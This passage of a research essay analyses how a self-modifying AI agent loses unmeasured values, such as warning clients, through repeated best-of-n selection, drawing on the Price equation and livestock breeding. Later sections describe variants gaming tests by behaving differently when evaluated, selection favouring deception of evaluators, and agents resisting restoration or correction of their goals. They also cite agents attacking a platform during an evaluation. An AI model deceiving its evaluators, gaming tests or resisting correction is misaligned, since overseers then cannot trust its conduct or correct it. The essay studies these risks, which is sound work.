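Evidence from existing systems supports the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers in place of human judges. The larger reward model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts from a language model, and its scores on random strings were ambiguous. This suggests that its errors are light-tailed. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already reported that pushing scores from small reward models too high makes the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are not independent.

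### How hard one round selects

The number of variants is only a rough guide to the strength of selection. A more general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far selection changes the mix of variants. Dividing each variant's probability of winning by its probability of turning up in a single draw gives a ratio, and the divergence is the natural logarithm of that ratio averaged over the winners, in nats.

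If no two variants have the same score, the divergence of winners from ordinary draws depends only on the number of variants, n. A variant that scores higher than a fraction F of all possible variants is n F^(n−1) times as common among winners as among ordinary draws. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log F. Log F averages −1/n among the winners, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats.

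Many researchers treated this formula as always exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the same variant is unlikely to turn up twice among the n, and it can be far too high otherwise. If there are only two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many draws the selector makes. An accounting agent with only two alterations to try would therefore gain almost nothing by testing 100 forks instead of a handful.

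The table applies the formula to the case in which T and E are independent standard normals.

| Variants tested | Winner's average score | Part of it that is T | Divergence, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.4 nats |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.2 nats |

Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats and improves T by less than the one before. The ratio n F^(n−1) is never larger than n, which limits the harm a single round can do. If one alteration in a million produces a disastrous variant, the best of 100 will be disastrous at most once in 10,000 rounds. An agent could weaken selection further by testing fewer variants or choosing at random among the good ones.

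However, a small divergence does not show that a rise in the score is genuine. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a change in the mix can raise the average score by any amount while keeping the divergence arbitrarily small, by making a few enormous scores slightly more common. With light-tailed scores, a small divergence allows only a small rise.

### When a gain on the test is reliable

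So far the agent has drawn its variants without looking at the test. If it instead designs new variants after seeing which jobs the old ones failed, it can fit the test more and more closely without getting better at bookkeeping. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) establishes when learning from limited data can still come with a general guarantee.

Wang and colleagues' answer depends on capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension. For a set of programs that answer yes or no, this is the largest number of examples on which the programs can between them produce every possible pattern of answers. They prove that an agent that modifies itself keeps a guarantee of learning, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the set of all programs it could reach through its own modification rule has a finite VC dimension. Limited capacity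 at each stage is not enough, because the limits may rise without end.

One of their examples is a learner that separates points on a line using the sign of a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its own measure of success. By degree 99 it can match any labels on 100 points, even labels from coin tosses, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that it will label other points correctly.

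Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule for accepting changes. The agent fixes a family of permitted programs with limited capacity before seeing the validation data, the examples set aside for testing. It then accepts a change only if the new program belongs to that family and lowers the validation error by at least 2ε + τ. The margin ε is large enough that, with high probability, every program in the family has a validation error within ε of its true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. The agent can reuse the same validation data many times, provided it does not use them to adjust the family or the thresholds.

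Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound of the same type, can be used to estimate how many jobs the test needs. For the original accounting agent and ten variants fixed in advance, 100 jobs guarantee with 95% confidence only that every score is within about 17 points of its long-run value. A rule like Two-Gate would therefore require a gain of about 35 points, and the winner gained six. Certifying a six-point gain would take about 3,400 jobs, or about 9,700 if the agent were choosing among a million variants. The number of jobs needed grows slowly with the number of variants, but the agent must fix the whole list before it sees any results. These are worst-case guarantees, so a gain too small to certify may still be real.

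The guarantees also assume that the test jobs are independent draws from the same distribution as the agent's real work, which is doubtful if clients' affairs change from year to year. They control only error as the test defines it. A longer test with the same kinds of mistake in its answer key would certify variants that reproduce those mistakes. If no item tests whether the agent warns clients, 3,400 jobs reveal no more about that habit than 100 do.

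## How unmeasured values are lost over many rounds

An agent that gains from one round of selection will probably run more rounds. The habit of warning clients may barely change in one round, but it can change a great deal over a hundred. An equation from evolutionary biology shows where the change comes from.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it before adapting evolutionary theory to AI systems that design their successors. Let v be the trait, w the number of offspring an individual leaves, and v′ the average of the trait among those offspring. A bar marks an average over the population, and E averages over all parents. Then

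Δv̄ = Cov(w/w̄, v) + E[(w/w̄)(v′ − v)]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. For the accounting agent, this is the change that the alterations introduce.

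The proof is simple arithmetic. The new average is the average of v′ with each parent weighted by w/w̄. Subtracting the old average of v, then adding and subtracting the weighted average of v, gives the two terms.

When one variant in ten survives, the winner's relative fitness is 10 and the others' is zero, so the covariance in the first term equals the winner's v minus the average v of the ten. Suppose the ten variants report 90% of doubtful figures on average, the winner reports 88%, and the winner's altered copies average 87%. Selection has lowered the average by 2 percentage points and alteration by 1, for a total change of −3 points.

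The equation holds for any trait, measured or not. However, predicting anything with it requires the values of both terms, and their values in the first round do not determine their values in the second.

### Three routes to loss

A value can decline because acting on it lowers the score, as giving warnings does if it takes time from other jobs. The covariance between the value and the score is then negative on average.

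A value that does not affect the score can decline by chance. Its covariance with the score is zero on average, but chance shifts accumulate over rounds because the next ten copies start from the winner's level and nothing restores the value to its original level.

Finally, alterations can damage a neutral value more often than they improve it. A habit may depend on several instructions that fit together, and there are usually more ways to break such an arrangement than to improve it. As Harris notes, biological mutations are similar in that most lower fitness. A variant whose warnings have broken can still pass the work test, which removes variants with broken bookkeeping.

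Selection can protect the score itself against this kind of damage. Biologists use the term "survival of the flattest" for cases where a genotype with moderate fitness beats a fitter one because its mutated offspring remain nearly as fit as their parent. Under Harris's formula for a bell-shaped fitness peak, a population with ten dimensions of variation and a mutation variance one-tenth of the peak's squared width grows at only 21% of the rate at the summit. A peak half as high but about three times as wide supports growth at 30% of the taller peak's summit rate, so its population takes over. An archive that keeps several lines of agents might likewise come to favour designs whose scores survive careless editing, but nothing in this process favours designs whose warnings survive it.

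If the habit helps with the bookkeeping itself, the covariance is positive and the habit grows stronger from round to round. Harris proves a similar long-run result for a model in which fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of descendants like itself. In that model, fitness concentrates at the highest reachable value. If human utility is correlated with fitness and has a lower bound, it settles at the level that maximal fitness predicts. Without a lower bound, catastrophes remain possible even at maximal fitness.

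### A hundred rounds

The routes are easier to compare if the habit is measured on a scale with no upper or lower limit. Let v be the log odds of a warning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of doubtful figures a variant reports to those it lets pass. A founder that reports 90% of doubtful figures has odds of nine to one, so its v is about 2.2.

In each round, the agent alters ten copies of the last winner and keeps the top scorer. It repeats this 100 times. The standard deviation of v among the ten copies is 0.1, which near 90% is a difference of less than one percentage point.

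- If v has a correlation of −0.1 with the score, the winner's v is on average 1.54 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0154 below that of the ten variants. (The best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in score.) Over 100 rounds, the expected loss is about 1.5.
- If v is neutral but alterations lower it by an average of 0.005 per round, the expected loss is 0.5.
- If v is neutral and alterations do no average damage, the expected change is zero. The variances of the rounds add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the final value has a standard deviation of 1.0.

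The wandering also occurs in the other cases, and the table includes it.

| Case | Expected change in v | Warning rate after that change | Chance that the habit ends weaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit costs score (correlation −0.1) | −1.5 | 66% | 94% |
| Neutral, damaged by alterations | −0.5 | 85% | 69% |
| Neutral, wandering only | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Habit helps score (correlation +0.1) | +1.5 | 98% | 6% |

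Wandering does more harm than its expected change of zero suggests. About two-thirds of runs end with a warning rate between 77% and 96%, and roughly one in 40 ends below 55%. Because a founder with a 90% warning rate has more room to fall than to rise, the average across runs drops to about 87%.

Steady losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while random wandering grows with the square root of that number. The loss from the negative correlation overtakes the standard deviation of the wandering after about 42 rounds, and the slower loss from damage would do so after 400. An agent that looked at a single line of descent after 20 rounds could therefore easily mistake a steady loss for chance, or chance for a steady loss.

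### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that a winner passes on its v in full, that new edits are independent of old ones, and that average v changes linearly with the score. If later edits tend to undo earlier ones, the habit will drift less. The calculation also assumes that the spread of v and its correlation with the score stay fixed for all 100 rounds, which is the least realistic of these assumptions.

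The correlation between the warning habit and the test score would probably change as the habit weakened. If warnings lower the score because they take time, their effect depends on how much variants differ in the number of warnings they send. The same difference in log odds changes that number about two and a half times as much at a warning rate of 66% as at 90%. The loss would therefore speed up for a while, then slow down once warnings were too rare to take much time.

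A correlation can also appear late. Early rounds may produce improvements that take nothing away from other work, such as removing a duplicated search. Once these run out, the remaining ways to go faster may all take time from something else. If the correlation is zero for 70 rounds and −0.1 for the last 30, the expected loss is about 0.46, and an agent that checked for a correlation in round 10 would have found none. The expected loss depends on the sum of the correlations over all the rounds.

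Reducing luck in the test score can increase the loss of the habit, because luck weakens the score's correlation with everything, including the habit. If luck accounts for half the variance of the score, removing it strengthens a correlation from −0.1 to −0.14 and raises the expected loss from 1.5 to 2.2. A longer test, which reduces the Goodhart effect from luck in one round, would therefore also select more efficiently against a habit that lowers the score.

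Testing more variants per round also speeds up the loss, but it raises the heritable gain in score by the same factor. Under these assumptions, the agent loses the same amount of the habit for each point of lasting improvement, whether it runs a few large rounds or many small ones.

### Side effects in farm animals

Breeders of farm animals have run a procedure like this for decades and have recorded many of the results. The standard formula for a side effect of selection, which Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, reproduce, is

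CR = i h₁ h₂ r σ

Here i is the selection intensity, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities of the selected trait and the other trait, r is the genetic correlation between them, and σ is the standard deviation of the other trait. The accounting example is a special case in which the habit is fully heritable, the intensity is 1.54, and h₁ times r is the correlation of −0.1.

The clearest side effects that Rauw and colleagues report are in poultry, where breeders selected almost entirely for body weight. One study compared a 1991 commercial broiler strain with a randomly mated line descended from 1957 stock. By 42 days of age, 9.7% of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the others. A leg bone disorder affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the others. The two lines came from different populations, so some of these differences may predate the selection.

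A better-controlled result comes from turkeys, where a line selected for weight was compared with an unselected line. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of the selected line died, compared with 1.6% of the controls. Selection for weight has also made male turkeys too heavy to mate naturally, so breeders use artificial insemination. This removed the only limit that reproduction itself would have placed on their weight.

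The results for pigs and cattle are more mixed. Boars from a line selected for fast, lean growth had more weakness in the hind legs than unselected boars (41.5% against 28.1%), but another experiment found no significant effect on front-leg soundness after five generations. In dairy cattle, high-yielding cows at the end of one 20-year experiment took 217 days to conceive after calving, compared with 74 for control cows, but this result is based on 20 cows. An experiment with 1,056 Jersey cows found a smaller difference, 110 days against 99, and one with 625 Holsteins found no significant difference in the trend.

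Some side effects were favourable. Heavier piglets tend to survive better, and piglet weight had genetic correlations of 0.41 and 0.50 with growth rate in two studies, so selecting for growth should also produce heavier piglets. Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects and acknowledge that desirable ones probably exist too. Their review therefore shows that selection on production can damage other traits, sometimes severely, but not how often. Van Marle-Köster and Visser reach a similar conclusion in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock* (2021) and add that the harm is often more pronounced on intensive farms.

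Dairy cattle are another example of a correlation that appeared late. A review that Rauw and colleagues cite found little or no association between milk yield and fertility in data from before 1970. Studies reported a negative association more often after 1975, as yields rose. In the Netherlands, the average cow gave 4,639 kg of milk per lactation in 1970 and 7,220 kg in 1996. These associations are only suggestive, because they come partly from farm records, in which changes in management can look like genetic effects.

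Rauw and colleagues explain the pattern with resource allocation theory. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, and whatever it uses to produce milk is not available for fighting disease or reproducing. Yield can rise without harm while the animal has resources to spare. After that, further gains must take resources from other functions, and Rauw and colleagues expect the traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first. They say the theory still needs quantitative research. If the theory is right, an unmeasured trait can look safe through many generations of selection and then decline quickly.

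Measuring the neglected trait helps, but correction takes time. According to the animal-breeding textbook from Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch platform for agricultural knowledge, breeders began giving much more weight to health and reproduction in about 2000, after fertility problems in dairy cows became apparent. Rauw and colleagues estimated that a changed breeding programme might need five to ten years to alter the genetic trend in commercial herds. A digital agent that had stored its original version could restore it at once if it noticed the problem.

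### Selecting hens by the cage

Sometimes a breeder can protect a trait without measuring it directly. Hens in shared cages may peck one another, occasionally to death, and a hen's own egg count does not measure the harm she does to the others. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare and productivity in livestock* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) defines an animal's total breeding value as its heritable effect on itself, plus its heritable effect on each group mate times the number of group mates. Suppose a hen's aggression lets her lay ten more eggs a year but makes each of her eleven cage mates lay two fewer. Her total effect is 10 − 22 = −12 eggs, yet a breeder who selects hens by their own egg counts will favour her.

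In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected whole groups. Beginning in 1982, he housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family according to the group's performance. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. In the sixth generation, mortality among unselected control hens kept in one-bird cages was similar, at 9.1%.

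Muir's experiment did not directly compare group and individual selection, because it had no matching line in which he chose the best individual hens. The control hens did not live in shared cages, so they cannot be used to measure how much of the improvement came from better conditions in those cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion study of behaviour, included a commercial strain from a separate stock, so ancestry may explain some of the differences between that strain and the selected hens.

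Ellen and colleagues report more direct evidence about individual selection in other species. When researchers kept unrelated quail in groups of 16 and selected the heaviest individuals, body weight fell slightly. Selecting individual flour beetles for larger populations made the next generation's populations smaller. In theory, this reversal cannot happen if all members of a group are clones, because an individual that harms its neighbours harms copies of itself.

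A digital agent can easily create that condition by testing each variant in a group of its own exact copies. This test would expose a variant that gains by slowing down other programs on the same machine, but not one that stops warning clients, since the clients are not in the group. Muir's method worked because the group's results included the harm from pecking, so he did not need to count pecks. For the accounting agent, the equivalent would be a score that includes what happens to clients later.

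### From breeding to designed alterations

The livestock evidence applies best where side effects come from a shared resource or a shared mechanism. An accounting agent with a time limit per job faces a trade-off much like the one between milk and fertility. One edit can also change several behaviours, as one gene can affect several traits. An agent that accepts several edits together may keep a harmful one because it comes with a useful one, much as neighbouring genes on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. But an agent's limits are often easier to lift than an animal's. For example, extending a time limit is easier than breeding a larger cow, and Rauw and colleagues expect that extra resources can prevent side effects.

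The numbers from breeding apply poorly to AI systems. Breeders mostly work with existing genetic variation, and their results depend on correlations that differ even between populations of one species. Harris emphasises that DNA mutations are small, random and approximately reversible, whereas an AI system may design a descendant that has little in common with itself. In his model, programs form an endlessly branching tree, and a line of descent never returns to an earlier program. The Price equation still applies, but its second term may be large and vary from one designer to the next, so a calculation that uses the same numbers for all 100 rounds is at best a rough guide.

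Design can also help preserve the value. The editor could cancel the expected loss in the costly case by strengthening the habit by only 0.0154 per round, about a sixth of the standard deviation among variants. A breeder can't do this, because breeders can only choose among the animals that are born. But the editor would have to know that the habit matters and be able to tell whether its edits were strengthening it. An editor that treats warnings as wasted time will remove them much faster than selection would.

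### Giving up a value piece by piece

An agent can lose a value without noticing, but it could also give one up knowingly if the value has many small parts. Suppose an agent cares about a million features of its life and can get twice as much of 999,999 of them by giving up the other one. Each such trade looks excellent, but after enough of them, almost nothing of the original is left. Bostrom's uploads face a similar risk when they hand over one mental function after another to more efficient programs, and people may face a milder version when they leave navigation to a phone and later writing to an AI. A value lost in a single identifiable step is easier to protect, because one check at that step is enough.

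Whether an agent that foresaw the whole sequence would stop depends on how the features combine into total value. If total value is the sum of the amounts of each feature, the agent would continue almost to the end, because each bargain removes one feature and doubles the rest, so the total grows until only two features are left. By its own standards, the agent has lost nothing worth keeping. Anyone who finds the outcome terrible must think that the features are worth more together than their sum, or that some of them cannot be traded for more of the others.

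Suppose a value has 100 parts, and each loss does more harm as fewer parts remain. Giving up any part gains the agent 1 unit, but the k-th loss also sets it back 0.02k units. The first loss sets it back only 0.02 units, and the 50th breaks even. An agent that stops there is 24.5 units better off than at the start, but if it goes on to give up all 100 parts, it ends up 1 unit worse off than at the start.

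This agent does not need foresight to stop in time. If it evaluates each step correctly and its standards stay the same, it will refuse the 51st step when it gets there. A series of steps that each make things better by one fixed standard cannot end in something worse by that standard. The agent can reach a result the founder would reject only if it misjudges the steps, its standards change along the way, or something else forces it to continue.

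An agent can easily misjudge small steps. If it valued every loss at 0.02 units, like the first, it would give up all 100 parts. In the 100-round example, the first round is expected to lower the warning rate from 90% by only about 0.14 percentage points. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the agent would have to test both versions on about 375,000 doubtful figures each. If the warning rate has fallen to 66% after 100 rounds, a comparison with the founder would need only about 22 figures each. An agent that compares each winner only with its parent can therefore miss a loss that would be obvious in a comparison with the founder.

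Foresight helps with this problem, because an agent that expects a hundred small losses can add them up before accepting the first. Changing standards are harder to guard against. The founder can decide in advance that the sequence should end at step 50, but a later version will be in charge by then, and it may no longer care about the values that have been lost.

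## What changes when the winning copy judges the next round

So far the accounting agent has selected winners with a fixed test, which doesn't measure whether variants warn clients but whose standard never gets worse. The agent could instead let its current version choose the next winner. That version can read a sample of each variant's work, notice that one has stopped warning clients, and count this against it. Scoring against an answer key would miss this. But alterations can also change how much the judge cares about warnings, and each winner brings its own level of concern to judging the next round.

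### How a small change in the judge alters the next choice

Suppose the judge rates each variant by taking its score on the 100 jobs and adding a weight times its warning rate, the percentage of doubtful figures it flags. The founder's weight is 0.7, so it would give up 0.7 points of score for one more percentage point of warnings.

1. The founder judges the first round. The winner has a better search tool, and an unrelated edit has lowered its weight to 0.6.
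2. That winner judges the second round. One variant scores 84 and reports 88% of doubtful figures, while another scores 82 and reports 91%. The founder would value the three extra percentage points at 2.1 points and keep the variant that scored 82. The new judge values them at only 1.8 points and keeps the one that scored 84.
3. The variant that scored 84 warns less often partly because it cares less about warnings, and its weight is 0.5. In the third round it considers a variant that scores two points more than its closest rival but has a warning rate 3.5 percentage points lower. It values the loss at 1.75 points and accepts. The previous judge would have valued it at 2.1 points and refused.

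Each judge chose correctly by its own standard. The agent drifted because the standard changed.

The effect over many rounds depends on how closely an agent's judgement follows its own habits. In the version of the 100-round example where the warning habit goes with lower scores, its correlation with the score is −0.1 and its standard deviation among the ten variants is 0.1 in log odds. If the judge ranks variants by score plus c times the habit, each measured in its own standard deviations, then for small c the habit changes on average by about 0.154(c − 0.1) in log odds per round. It therefore grows if c is above 0.1 and shrinks if c is below 0.1.

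Suppose the founder's c is 0.12. If every later judge uses the same c, the expected gain over 100 rounds is about 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.0, and the warning rate ends below 55% in about one run in 100. Suppose instead that c falls by 0.1 for each unit of log odds the habit loses and rises by 0.1 for each unit it gains. A chance drop in the habit then lowers c, which makes a further drop more likely. The expected gain rises to about 0.7, but the standard deviation rises to about 2.6, and the warning rate ends below 55% in about one run in seven. In some of those runs c becomes negative, meaning that the judge treats warnings as a waste of time.

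The link between a copy's conduct and its judgement is an assumption, and a weaker link would produce less feedback. The feedback also helps in some runs, when chance produces a judge that gives more weight to warnings and it picks successors that give them even more. Letting the winning copy judge is therefore not always worse than using a fixed judge, but the results are much less predictable.

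### Whether an agent would protect its goals

An agent that cares about warnings has a reason not to let a version that cares less about them judge the next round. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions pursue it too. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The paper allows for rare exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products.

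Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. They imagine agents that can rewrite themselves in any way at any time, and they compare three ways of evaluating a rewrite:

- A "realistic" agent predicts how the rewrite will change its later actions and judges the results by its present utility function.
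- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. If a chess program of this kind found a command that set its utility to the maximum in every situation, it would use the command and stop caring about chess.
- An "ignorant" agent overlooks the effect of the rewrite on its later choices, so it is indifferent between a harmless rewrite and a ruinous one.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version will act as well as the original would have, judged by the original's utility function. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that rewrite themselves only for a strict gain. The 2016 proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

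The accounting agent judges by its present standards, so it is not hedonistic. However, a realistic agent depends on predicting the effects of alterations, and the accounting agent tests them because it cannot predict those effects well. When neither prediction nor testing reveals a change, the accounting agent is in the same position as the ignorant agent. Some common learning methods have the same weakness. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Q-learning, which estimates the value of each available action, fails the requirement that an agent predict how self-modification affects its later behaviour.

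An agent can therefore protect its goals only against changes it detects, and small undetected losses can add up. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how bad this can get. Their agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor γ, so its total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). At the start, its choices fall short of the best possible total by at most ε. By step t, its self-modifications may be costing it as much as

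min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

in expected future utility. The reason is that a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start may accept a much larger one later. If γ is 0.95, the most it can obtain is 20 units. An initial tolerance of 0.2 units, or 1% of the maximum, allows a loss of about 2 units after 45 steps and all 20 after 90.

By contrast, a perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function does not get worse over time. If the function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because its later versions keep pursuing the same slightly wrong goal. This supports distinguishing a fixed, flawed test from a series of judges that each make small errors in choosing the next judge.

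These are worst cases, and they assume nobody corrects the agent from outside. The speed of the decline also depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. If γ were 0.999, an agent with a tolerance of 1% could reach a total loss only after about 4,600 steps. An agent that gives distant rounds nearly full weight has much more reason to be careful about who judges them.

An agent that tends to protect its goals will also tend to protect a change to them that went unnoticed. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. A winner that had lost its concern for warnings would likewise have a reason to oppose restoring the founder.

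### Evolution on a tree of programs

In Harris's model, each program designs its successors, forming a branching tree. Program m produces design n with probability Q(n, m). Humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this is the program's fitness, f. The model calculates the next generation by multiplying each program's current amount by its fitness and dividing the result among its possible designs according to their probabilities.

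In this model, a program's own fitness may say little about its long-run success. Let Z(s) be the size of a program's line after s generations, starting from one unit. The lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows without limit,

which is the average factor by which the line multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations the line that started with the fitter program has a size of 2, and the other has a size of about 38. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 1.5.

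A descendant cannot have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. Some programs have no lineage exponent because the limit does not exist, but if every program has one, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's shrinks towards a zero share of the population. Selection thus favours programs whose descendants are also good at designing successors. The accounting agent cannot select for this directly if it keeps only one variant per round, because it deletes the other lines before it can see how well their descendants perform.

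Nothing in the model so far makes fitness rise. Each program might design exactly one successor, and each successor might be worse than the last. Harris's long-run result for bounded fitness therefore needs a further condition, called η-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever clones itself. If the fitness that programs can reach has a finite upper limit f*, almost the whole population eventually has a fitness close to f*. The proof compares how fast different groups grow:

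1. Choose a fitness level a that is below f* but above (1 − η)f*.
2. Some program in the tree has a fitness above a. Its locked copies keep that fitness, so their line multiplies by more than a in every generation.
3. The population outside the locked lines with fitness above a multiplies by at most a. Programs with fitness of a or less cannot do better. Unlocked programs with higher fitness send at least a fraction η of their offspring into those locked lines, so the rest of their offspring multiply by at most (1 − η)f*.
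4. The locked lines with fitness above a therefore take over, and this is true however close a is to f*.

The population ends up consisting almost entirely of programs that no longer redesign themselves. Under a weaker condition, every program has at least a probability η of producing some descendant as fit as itself. The long-run geometric average of the population's fitness is then only guaranteed to be at least η times the maximum fitness f*, or a tenth of the maximum if η is 0.1, and fitness can fluctuate forever.

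The finite limit on fitness also matters, because without it a new program may be so much fitter than its predecessors that its descendants outnumber all the old locked copies, even if most of its own children fail. With η-locking at 0.1, programs with zero fitness can then repeatedly make up almost 90% of the population, even as average fitness keeps reaching new highs. The accounting agent's work test has such a limit, but a ranking by fees would not.

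Selection can converge to the highest fitness and still lose values that fitness does not include. A locked copy keeps its whole program, including any failure to warn clients, so the copies that take over may be excellent at bookkeeping but never send a warning.

### When deception adds to fitness

Harris also considers programs that gain fitness both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that the two contributions add together and that programs pass them on independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With η-locking and bounded fitness, selection then drives both contributions to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute at most 80 units and deception at most 20, total fitness can approach 100 only if both approach their limits.

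The result that selection *maximises* both deception and capability depends heavily on the two being independent. If a unit of deception used up time that would have produced two units of capability, the fittest programs would not deceive at all. If that time would have produced only half a unit of capability, they would deceive as much as possible but be less capable than they could have been. Selection for at least some deception needs a weaker assumption, that a little deception adds more fitness than it takes away.

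Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators, although they could still gain by exploiting errors in the test. If the accounting agent's variants are scored against an answer key, they cannot gain by pretending to care about clients, but they also get no credit for actually caring. If the current version of the agent does the judging, it can give credit for warnings, but a variant can then gain by misleading it about how often it will warn clients later.

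### Where the model fits one agent badly

In Harris's model, humans allocate the resources and the fitness function stays the same from generation to generation. If the winning copy judges the next round, the fitness function may change each time. The convergence result then no longer applies, because there is no fixed f* to approach. The agent might instead keep pursuing targets that change with its judges.

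The model also has many lines growing side by side, whereas the accounting agent keeps one survivor. A locked copy would be among the nine the agent deletes, unless the agent stored it separately. Some current agents also merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems, which the tree does not allow.

The programs in the model don't communicate or adapt their designs to what other programs and humans are doing. This is a serious omission for variants of one agent, which begin with the same memories and could easily cooperate. They could also compete, and either behavior would change what a test result means.

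### Variants with a stake in the result

If the accounting agent pursues goals, its ten variants do too, and each may prefer to be the survivor even if it doesn't fear deletion. By the goal-preservation argument, a variant whose values differ from its rivals' has a reason to win so that its own values will shape later rounds. It may then do whatever wins during the test and something else afterwards (an adversarial Goodhart effect).

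Playing to the test can preserve an unmeasured value as well as destroy it. Suppose one variant cares strongly about warning clients and knows that the work test doesn't score it. If it stops to write warnings during the test, it may run out of time and lose. If it skips them until it has won, its concern for warnings survives. If the judge does check for warnings, a variant that thinks they waste time could send them until it takes over and then stop. In both cases, conduct during the test is weak evidence of conduct at work. Selection would then favour variants that can tell a test from real work, whatever they intend to do afterwards.

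A variant that expects to lose may also agree to give up some of its values if the judge will keep it. *Rational agents have universal drives* similarly suggests that a defeated military system would accept a change that keeps some of its original goals rather than be destroyed.

Such behaviour requires a variant that detects that it is being tested, has goals for what happens after the test, and can adjust its conduct accordingly. A simple bookkeeping program would meet none of these conditions. More capable agents already show an interest in how others score them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the scorer worked.

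### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman argues that selection can favour emulations that are willing to be deleted. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation in its most productive state, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations that wanted to survive individually would try to avoid this arrangement.

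In a competitive market, people would keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely covered the cost of its hardware. Even a modest advantage would then let superorganisms outbid other emulations for computing power. In the talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman applied the argument to related intelligent programs in general.

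A copy might accept deletion because it does not regard it as death. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological connection is what matters in survival, and another copy may provide plenty of it. In a survey that Shulman cites, slightly over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the question was about a person's successor, not about copies that exist side by side. A losing accounting variant has even less reason to think it survives in the winner, because the two differ. It might still accept deletion for the sake of a shared cause, as a soldier might accept death.

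An emulation could also encourage loyalty among its copies for selfish reasons. If A creates B and C and cares about them equally, B and C will best serve A's wishes if they care equally about each other. Shulman proposes checking loyalty through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software, then making any number of copies from a state that passed.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to maintain than this suggests, and less necessary. A mind's values may not be a separate component that can be copied unchanged into every part of a system. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. Always returning to one saved copy would also slow innovation, since the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.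 Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. Copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist, including that their lives end when they can no longer pay for them.

Hanson's objection about innovation applies directly to the accounting agent, which selects among altered copies to keep the improvements and may keep changed values along with them.

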